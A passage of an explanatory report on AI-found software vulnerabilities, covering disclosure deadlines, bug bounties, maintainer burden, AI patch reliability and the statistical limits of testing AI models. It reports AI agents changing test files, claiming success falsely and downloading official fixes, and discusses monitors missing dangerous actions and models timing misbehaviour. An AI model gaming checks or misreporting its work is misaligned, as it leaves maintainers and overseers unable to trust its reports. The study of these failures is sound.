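| Anthropic, high or critical | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Anthropic, less severe | 90 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, already exploited | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Project Zero, standard deadline | 90 days | 60 days from February | 30 days |

Other finders have given vendors more time. The Zero Day Initiative has traditionally allowed 120 days. In its June 2025 policy for flaws found in other people's software, OpenAI set no fixed timeline for disclosure by default, partly because it expected AI to find complex bugs that would take longer to fix.

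Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows some flexibility in its deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress can request a 14-day extension, or seven more days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator. After a patch, it will generally wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. A Chinese summary of the announcement, IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), adds that Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for flaws in critical infrastructure and those that require a change to a technical standard.

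When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view. Claude rates far more flaws high or critical than maintainers do, so this policy could often lengthen the deadline. Of the findings that both had rated by September, at least four in ten would get 45 days under the maintainer's rating instead of 30 under Claude's. Maintainers who need more time also have a reason to rate flaws as less severe.

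Garrity complained that the earlier policy promised in one place to share details as soon as a patch was out, and in another to wait 45 days after the patch. The new version has the same two promises with different numbers. Anthropic probably means to publish a short notice first and the full details later, but a maintainer planning a release needs to know which details come when.

Anthropic also commits not to send a project a large batch of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. This keeps the backlog at Anthropic instead of at the project. It spares the maintainer and means fewer people know about each flaw, but users remain exposed to anyone who finds it independently, and the disclosure clock hasn't started. At its pace from May to November, Anthropic would need more than three and a half years to report the roughly 28,000 candidates still waiting in November. Many of them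 are probably false or duplicates, but a real flaw among them could wait far longer to be reported than the 60 days that the new policy removes.

Maintainers also had only about six weeks' notice of the change, while Project Zero gave vendors more than a year to prepare for a 30-day limit. IT之家 reports that from 1 January Anthropic will publish serious flaws that are overdue and still unpatched. If there are many, operators will face a surge of public flaws with no patches available.

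### Why curl stopped keeping most flaws secret

The curl project has gone further than any of these finders by handling low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg writes that over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity, so most curl reports now have no private window.

Stenberg expects public reports to attract help with judging a flaw, writing the advisory and checking the fix. After each release, outsiders with AI tools already search the new fixes for mistakes and for similar flaws nearby, and the curl project would like them to do this before the release. Distributors that package curl can also prepare earlier. The simplified model includes only the harm publication does to users who lack a patch, but publication may also make repair easier. If publishing a minor flaw causes little extra damage, even a small amount of help makes it worthwhile.

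Somebody could publish a serious flaw by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because finders almost never understate a problem. The project considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but finders can appeal through the CVE programme and get a CVE from someone else.

This approach depends on willing volunteers, so it may work less well for a small library that millions of programs use but whose code hardly anyone reads. Help can also burden a project. Stenberg described a sharp rise in AI-assisted code contributions of mixed quality in October, and curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time.

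### Paying people to find flaws

Bounty programmes pay finders to report flaws to the people who can fix them. For the most valuable flaws, these programmes compete with buyers who want working attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite the broker Crowdfense, which in 2024 offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. Those prices are for exclusive, reliable exploits, so a cheap AI-generated bug report doesn't compete with them directly.

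*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares two ways of handling flaws. In one, a company pays finders and shares the details with its subscribers so they can protect themselves. In the other, CERT relied on volunteers and warned everyone. An unregulated market almost always did worse for society than CERT, because the company gains from leaking information about flaws. Leaks endanger non-subscribers, which makes a subscription more valuable. If the company can't or won't leak, the market does better, but a publicly funded body that pays finders does better still.

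Project Glasswing also gives some defenders an advantage over others, but the comparison has limits. Anthropic reports open-source flaws to the maintainers, whose patches are available to everyone, and nothing suggests that it has leaked any of the flaws. Kannan and Telang's result is still a reason to watch what happens to unpublished findings, particularly if companies start selling early access to them.

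A bounty can also attract too many reports. Suppose a flaw earns $1,000 and a report has a 5% chance of being genuine, so the sender can expect $50 per report. That isn't worth a day's writing, but if an AI model can write a report for a dollar, it is worth sending hundreds. If the maintainer takes two hours to read each one, at $100 an hour, the project spends an average of $4,000 on labour to find each genuine flaw, in addition to the reward.

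The curl project faced this problem in 2025, when the share of genuine reports dropped. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes what the project tried first. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. The project banned users, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty, which had run since April 2019, ended on 31 January 2026 (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, 2026). The project also moved its reports from the bounty company HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, then decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

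It is unclear how much ending the rewards helped. Invented reports soon became rare, but AI models were also getting better. The total number of reports still rose, so people evidently had other reasons to send them, such as getting credit for a CVE or advertising a security tool. Ending rewards can discourage people who only want money, but not companies that profit from being seen to find flaws.

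Google kept paying bounties. According to Pesoli and colleagues, its programmes gave finders more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and it later adjusted its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the most valuable kinds of finding. A company with a large security team can use bounties to direct what people look for, but a volunteer project still has to read the reports to find out which are worth paying for.

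### Who bears the cost

Finding flaws has quickly become easier. Anthropic notes that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the start of 2025, and over 85% this year. Much of the remaining work falls on people who had no say in when the search happened.

Open-source maintainers can't easily refuse to fix flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes that no law forces them to, but that ignoring a real flaw would betray users. Some curl developers also sell support contracts that require them to deliver secure releases. Most volunteers have no such income, while the companies that build products on their code can use the fixes for free.

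OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service, sends projects unchecked reports and leaves the maintainers to check them. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic generally accepts only established ones that matter to infrastructure or users' security. In *OSS Scanner* (2026), KIberblick argues that the service solves Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by moving triage to the maintainers, and that whether it helps them depends on how much time they have. For a well-staffed project, getting a report months earlier may be worth some extra checking.

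The curl team volunteered to take part but had doubts afterwards. In its email, Anthropic rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity and one as medium, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 reports by hand over several days so that they wouldn't overwhelm the team. He considers the reports high quality but far too long, with too many bugs labelled as vulnerabilities. The team classed 80% of them as just bugs, compared with about 43% of other reports earlier in the year. He thinks curl should reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But he accepts that other people with AI tools would probably have sent many of the same reports, so leaving wouldn't remove all the work.

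### Money for maintainers

Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Project Glasswing. Of this, $2.5 million went to the Open Source Security Foundation and its project Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work on widely used open-source software, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. In August Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund will support patching, automation that other projects can copy, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large grants.

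The $35 million consists of credits for using Claude. These can pay for reproducing flaws, drafting patches and running tests, but they don't pay volunteers for their time. The $4 million in cash is a better guide to how much human work Anthropic has funded. Divided among the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, it comes to about $790 a report, or three to eight hours of work at the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume. That would cover many of curl's easier reports but not those that take days. This calculation overstates the money available for each report, because the organisations also have other security work to pay for, and some of the maintainers who received reports may have received none of the money.

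### What the law requires of manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts more of the responsibility on companies that sell software and connected devices. Its vulnerability reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026 (TNW, 2026). When manufacturers learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, they have 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

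This duty doesn't cover most of the flaws that AI has found, because nobody is known to have exploited them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer, and if they write a fix, they must share it.

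In the disclosure model, this makes a manufacturer bear a larger share of users' losses, which gives it more reason to patch quickly even without a deadline. The law could also lead companies that now take volunteers' code for free to send them useful fixes. But it doesn't require manufacturers to pay for the maintainer's review, and it could increase the number of reports, because many companies would scan the same component and report the same flaw. Its main duties don't apply to volunteers who don't sell their software, and organisations that support open-source projects have lighter duties.

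### Should finders supply the fix, or pay for it?

One proposal is that nobody should report a flaw without a tested fix. The first section's example, in which checking a report costs $200, half of reports are genuine, preparing a fix costs $500 and reviewing it $300, shows how much work this would shift:

| What the finder sends | Maintainer's cost per accepted fix |
|---|---|
| Unchecked report | $1,200 |
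| Checked report | $800 |
| Checked report with a tested fix | $300 |

The table covers the case where the maintainer trusts the finder's check and the fix is good. A bad fix can take more work than no fix, because somebody has to find out what is wrong with it. The benefit also varies between projects. According to Stenberg, curl reports rarely contain fixes, but extra patches would help the team little because most of its work is checking the reports. Projects whose maintainers have asked for time to design patches could gain more from a good draft.

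A strict rule requiring a fix with every report would suppress useful warnings. A student who finds a serious flaw in a hospital device may have no way to build or test a patch, and users are better off with an incomplete report than with none. It is more reasonable to expect fixes from companies that run searches at scale and have the staff and computing power to test them. Anthropic already promises in its policy to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one and to offer help finishing it.

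Another idea is to charge reporters a deposit and return it if the report is genuine. With a $100 deposit, someone whose reports are genuine 5% of the time would lose an average of $95 per report, while someone who is right 90% of the time would lose $10. In his 2025 post *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg thought such a fee would slow the flood of reports but seemed hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and curl had no system for collecting it. Someone whose report is rejected might also publish the flaw or sell it.

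Large finders could instead pay for maintainers' time. If Anthropic had paid for four hours' work at $150 an hour on each of its 5,087 reports, it would have spent about $3.1 million, less than a tenth of the value of the credits in its new fund. Finders would also have to pay for time spent on rejected reports, or maintainers would have a reason to accept doubtful flaws. Funding wouldn't immediately add people who understand an old codebase, and some volunteers don't want a second job, but existing maintainers could use the money to work fewer hours elsewhere or train others. A 30-day deadline would also be easier to justify if maintainers were paid, because they would have a better chance of meeting it.

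## Can AI write the fixes as well as find the flaws?

An AI system that wrote reliable fixes would help maintainers meet shorter deadlines without more staff. In most cases, AI models can already write a patch that stops a reported crash, often within an hour. But when researchers checked such patches more closely, they usually found that a third to a half were wrong or incomplete.

### The steps of a repair

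Most automated systems work through the same steps as a careful programmer:

1. Run the program on an input that triggers the flaw. A tool called a sanitizer stops the program at the first illegal use of memory and lists the functions that were running.
2. Find the cause, which may be in code that ran much earlier.
3. Write a change to the code.
4. Rebuild the program and run the triggering input again, to check that the crash is gone.
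5. Run the project's own tests, to check that nothing else has broken.
6. Send the patch to the maintainer, who decides whether to accept it.

If a check fails, the system gives the error message to the model and asks it to try again. Some systems also ask a second model whether the patch fixes the cause, or fuzz the patched program for a few minutes to look for new crashes.

### Why a fix is harder to check than a flaw

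One crashing input is enough to prove a flaw, because anyone can run it and see the result. But a fix has to work for every input that could reach the faulty code, and it has to preserve what the program is meant to do. Testers can't try every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 585 years to finish.

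*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that stopped a crash in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, but left its cause in place. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. The compiler should pass up to 14 values to a function one by one, and 15 or more as a list. The cause was a wrong number in one condition, which sometimes made the compiler pass 15 values one by one. Given a count of 15, the virtual machine treated the first value as a list and read memory it should not have touched.

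The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred to confirm that the first value was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still passed the values wrongly. Other functions had no such check, so a similar program could still trigger the flaw. If the first value was a list, the new check let it through, and the patched function used the contents of that list in place of the 15 values. The program then gave a wrong answer without warning.

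A patch can also stop a crash by rejecting input that the program should accept. PHP's range function lists the numbers between two limits, and it used to crash on range(9.9, []), where the second limit is an empty list. PHP checked whether both limits were text by adding the code numbers for their types. Text has code 6, so two pieces of text total 12, but so do a decimal number (5) and a list (7). *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two patches that stop this crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The developers' patch still accepts range(9.9, '0') because PHP allows a limit to be a number written as text. A more defensive patch rejects it with an error, which would break any website that relies on it. Nobody could tell from the crash alone which inputs PHP is supposed to accept.

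### DARPA's contest

The US defence research agency DARPA ran the largest test of fully automatic repair so far, the AI Cyber Challenge, and held the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse its design and results in *SoK*. Many of them belonged to the winning team, but they also worked with the organisers and had the full competition data.

Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing time and $50,000 in credits for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones, in code from 24 open-source C or Java projects. A correct patch earned three to six points and a demonstration of a flaw earned one or two, with faster submissions earning more. Each patch had to withstand the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, so a system could not score by blocking only its own example.

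Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of those found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. In the final they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

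DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any success as a task, including proving a flaw or judging somebody else's report, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates the cost of a repair because it includes searching for flaws and work duplicated across seven teams.

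The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these and 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. So the teams patched about half of the unplanted flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to patch. In a later test, an ordinary coding agent correctly patched 33 of the 63 when researchers gave it the crashing inputs.

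Unreliable software hurt some teams more than weak AI did. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and a bug in another team's submission system held back most of its patches. Seven of the Java flaws were not patched by any team. Four of these were infinite loops, which give a repair system little information about where to look.

### Fixes that maintainers have accepted

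A contest can't show whether maintainers would accept the patches. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026, but it doesn't say how many fixes the projects accepted.

Google DeepMind's repair system, CodeMender, has a clearer record. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, or about three a week, including to some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Particle News' *DeepMind introduces CodeMender, an autonomous agent to fix software vulnerabilities* adds that researchers still reviewed every patch after CodeMender had tested it and had a second model criticise it.

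In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continually fuzzes open-source programs. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, CodeMender drafts a patch to go with the report. It checks that the program still compiles, that the crash is gone and that the tests pass. A Google engineer then reviews the patch before the maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram describe this review as temporary. They don't say how many patches maintainers have accepted.

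OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, started a joint programme in June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes Trail of Bits engineers working full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects, where they found hundreds of security issues. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the projects merged 37 patches in the first week. Some of these patches added tests or security scanning, so the number of flaws fixed was smaller.

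Companies that fix their own code report much larger numbers. Users of the Claude Security tool, for example, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The tool can propose a fix for each flaw it finds, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these proposals the companies used unchanged, or how many of the finished patches were incomplete.

People still did much of the work of fixing the 271 bugs at Mozilla. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that more than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox fixes. TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* reports that the team asked AI for a patch for every bug but usually couldn't use it directly, and engineers treated it as a model for their own patch. Such a draft can still save time.

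### How many patches that pass the tests are wrong?

Several studies have taken AI patches that passed the usual checks and examined them more strictly.

Zhang and colleagues ran two agents on the contest's planted flaws, Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code and the winning team's simple repair agent MultiRetrieval. Both used a language model from early 2025. Two experts then read each patch that passed the automatic checks. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run but left the mistake that made it endless. One gave the edges of images the wrong colours, and another introduced a memory leak.

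Le and colleagues tested an AI agent on 112 real bugs from 84 projects. When developers fix a bug, they often add a test of how the program should behave afterwards. The researchers hid these tests from the agent and ran them on its patches. This is stricter than running the project's older tests, which about 95% of patches passed whether or not they were good.

PatchBench consists of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, chosen to be difficult. The developers had fixed each one outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent couldn't find the right place just by reading the report. PatchBench tested each patch on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version, and ran the project's tests.

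| Study | Repair system | Patches that passed the first checks | Share that failed the closer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiRetrieval with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57 | 46% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33% |
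| Shen, Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 39% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because each study used different flaws and checks. PatchBench's 39% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary flaws. Some of the failures in Le and colleagues' study may be acceptable patches, since a developer's test can require a design choice that wasn't in the bug report.

Across all 11 systems on PatchBench, an average of 83.1% of patches stopped the reported crash, but only 45.3% passed every check. The best system solved 59.2% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any system. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best system's score only to 61.5%. In half of its failures, that system had added a check close to the crash, much as the agent did in mruby. Another system stopped an overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

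Even PatchBench's checks miss some mistakes. Shen, Li and colleagues read the best system's successful patches and found that 7.1% left part of the cause unfixed.

*PatchBench* also shows how older benchmarks can overstate how well AI fixes flaws. On one benchmark made from public flaws, the best system stopped 97.3% of the crashes, but about a quarter of the patches from three leading agents closely resembled the developers' published fixes. The models may have remembered those fixes from training. PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrites the code around them, which cut the share of close matches to almost zero. Le and colleagues also caught one agent downloading the official fix from the web.

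Stricter checking before submission seems to help. In DARPA's final, about 16% of the winning team's patches were wrong, as were 21% of Trail of Bits' patches. Both teams tested patches against several crashing inputs or had a model review them. Two other teams had error rates of 68% and 77%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs.

An agent's report that its patch worked is not a sufficient check. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) found that Claude Code reported success on every task, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had changed the test files. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a hand audit of patches from three repair tools. Some patches prevented the illegal memory access but could silently mishandle bad input.

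Wrong patches lower the repair fraction. If defenders patch 90% of their finds in time but a third of the patches leave the flaw usable, the real repair fraction is 0.6. In the 100-flaw illustration, when each side finds 90% of the flaws, this leaves the attacker with about 41 usable flaws instead of 17. People may also stop looking at a flaw once they believe they have fixed it, while attackers can study the patch to see what it missed.

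Using AI patches that sometimes fail can still be much better than fixing very few flaws. Suppose defenders now fix 12% of the flaws they find. If they use AI to patch 60%, and a third of those patches fail, they fix 40%, and the number of flaws the attacker can use drops from 80 to 58. This calculation leaves out the new bugs and broken features that patches can cause, which are often the maintainer's main worry.

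### Can a second AI catch the bad patches?

If people can't read every patch, another model could review them first. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, using three Claude 5.5 models and 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the results. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort and could run its own tests.

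At every setting, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. They accepted fewer at higher effort, with the largest model's rate falling from 67% at low effort to 45% at high effort. They rejected only about 9% of correct patches. The reviews were also cheap, at about nine cents each for the largest model.

Suppose 40 of 100 AI patches are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the good ones. It lets through 18 wrong patches and about 55 good ones, so the share of wrong patches drops from 40% to 25%. The maintainer has fewer patches to read but still has to read each one before accepting it.

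These were ordinary bugs, so the rates for security patches may differ. Of the 55 wrong patches, 32 failed to do something the original bug report may not have required, so some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes are debatable. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI code review tool, but that gives them little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

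Defenders who fix flaws one at a time never get complete coverage, because nobody knows how many remain. They can also make a whole type of mistake impossible or harmless. In C and C++, a program that miscounts can read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java normally prevent this, so the same miscount stops the program or produces a wrong answer instead.

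Google started writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025, according to Google's figures. The yearly number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share didn't shrink only because other kinds of flaws increased. Google didn't run a controlled experiment, and other security work over the same years probably helped.

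Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, such as letting a user skip a password check. Rust also lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", and the compiler can't guarantee that those sections use memory correctly.

AI also makes it more practical to rewrite old programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Claude ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. A person would have to read about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, to get through that much code in the same time, so a project this fast has to rely mainly on tests.

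Tests are more useful for a port than for a security fix, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Developers can run both on millions of inputs and investigate every difference. But a faithful port also copies the old program's logic errors, and it may have new errors that appear only on inputs the developers didn't try. To measure how much safer a port is, they would have to search both versions equally hard and compare the flaws they found in each.

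A smaller step is to add protection to the existing code. CodeMender annotated parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts bounds checks on memory access. DeepMind says these checks would have blocked the exploit for CVE-2023-4863, a libwebp flaw that attackers used in 2023. Such checks usually turn an overflow into a crash, so an attacker may still be able to crash the program.

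Machine-checked proofs offer the most complete coverage. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A computer then checks each step. This is close to what Schell proposed for his security kernel in 1979. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C met its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

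Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of such proofs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) by testing compilers with random programs. They reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found bugs only in the parts the proof didn't cover, although they used about six years of processor time looking for others.

AI models can now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so proofs about software may become much easier to produce. People would still have to get the specification right. If a specification for PHP's range function required only that the function never crash, the defensive patch that rejects valid inputs would satisfy it. A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and any software it doesn't cover, and someone has to update it when the code changes.

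### Which steps still need people?

AI systems can reproduce most crashes, rebuild the program and run the tests by themselves. They still often misidentify the cause or write an incomplete change, so someone has to check their work. This technical limit is shrinking. In Le and colleagues' study, the share of crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' test fell from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 33% with Opus 4.7, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

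Better models won't entirely settle what a program should do. A model can infer a lot from the code and its documentation, but if those leave a case open, the maintainers have to choose. They can make some of these choices in advance by writing tests and specifications, which will help check every later patch, whoever writes it.

Maintainers who accept a patch also have to look after the new code for years and answer to users if it fails. Some projects refuse AI-written code, and Google doesn't send them CodeMender's patches. Operators of critical infrastructure have been cautious too. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that fewer than five operators had signed agreements to let the company look for flaws. Of those that hadn't, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission.

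This reluctance is hard to separate from reasonable doubts about quality, because none of these studies measured how often people's patches are wrong under the same conditions. Le and colleagues and PatchBench both compared AI patches with human fixes that had already been checked. People's fixes fail too, and PatchBench discarded some flaws because the developers' official fix hadn't removed the cause. In a fairer test, experts and AI systems would get the same flaws and the same amount of time, and reviewers would judge the patches without knowing who wrote them. If AI did at least as well and maintainers still insisted on reading every patch, their reasons would be mainly trust and responsibility. At present, AI's error rates alone are a good reason to read every patch.

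## How much can testing rule out in an AI model?

Auditors can't put an AI model in every situation it will meet, just as testers can't run a patched program on every input. To show that a model never behaves dangerously, an auditor needs complete coverage, as a software defender does. Each situation in which the model would behave dangerously is like a software flaw, and missing one can be enough to allow serious harm. As with the system of 1,000 components, a tiny risk in each use adds up over a billion uses.

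The parallel with software is imperfect because a software flaw usually does no damage until an attacker looks for it, while ordinary users can set off a model's bad behaviour by accident. People who try to trick a model into helping with a crime are more like attackers, and so is a model that waits for a good moment to misbehave.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its real uses, and an auditor runs n independent tests drawn at random from those uses. The chance that all n tests are clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely, so the highest rate left satisfies:

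(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
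| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even the result in the last row doesn't rule out harm, because a model that fails once in a billion uses on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. To show with the same 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the auditor would need about 58 billion clean tests.

Engineers met this limit long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 test machines. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of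 Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought that demonstrating such reliability was more often out of reach than achieving it.

AI tests can be run much faster than aircraft can log flight hours. If a short test costs one cent, three billion tests cost $30 million, which a large AI company could afford. If each test is a long task that costs $20, the same number costs $60 billion. Dangerous behaviour by AI agents may appear only in long tasks, which are the most expensive to test in large numbers.

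The bound also requires independent tests. An auditor who runs 100 scenarios 100 times each has 10,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, they give little more information than 100 tests, and the bound is about 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero failure counts published by AI developers. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither number can simply be used as n. A reported rate of 0% gives no bound unless the number of tests is also reported.

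Developers can try to get around the limit by combining safeguards. Suppose a dangerous action gets through only if three safeguards all miss it, and each has passed 3,000 tests without a miss. Each then misses at most about one dangerous action in 1,000. If their misses are independent, at most about one in a billion gets past all three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume independence, which is 3 divided by the total number of tests. Here the total is 9,000, so the bound is one in 3,000. The bound holds because each safeguard must miss at least as often as all three miss together. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem with backup software, whose claimed reliability depends on separately written versions failing independently. AI monitors built from similar models may well miss the same actions.

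### Better tests instead of more tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. With 520 random prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so the same benchmark provides almost no evidence about rare harms.

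A targeted attack can provide more evidence than a random prompt. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 random prompts to provide as much evidence about whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. But if the attack succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed attempt provides no evidence. Auditors rarely know these success rates, though they can estimate them on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

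Targeted search finds failures but does not show how often they would happen in real use. A failure that an auditor finds after a million attempts with an optimised attack may be one that no user would ever trigger.

### Forecasting from near misses

Recording only whether a test passed discards information. Two safe answers look the same even if the model had a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to one query and a one-in-a-billion chance of giving one to the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each query, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. It then forecasts the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

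If p_n is the chance of a dangerous answer to the riskiest query expected among n, their method assumes that for large n:

−log(p_n) = c × n^(−k)

They fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in n shrinks −log(p_n) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query among 100 has a one in 10^8 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest among 1,000 has a one in 10^6 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 2.5 for a million. The riskiest query among a million would then have roughly a one in 340 chance of producing a dangerous answer. An auditor who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

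Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their settings, they did so 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake. They also used multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer to these questions were off by an average of five percentage points.

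Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and they didn't study what happens when this is false. They checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of queries. The method also relies on near misses in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains one particular phrase, queries without the phrase may show no sign of the danger, and the fitted curve won't predict it.

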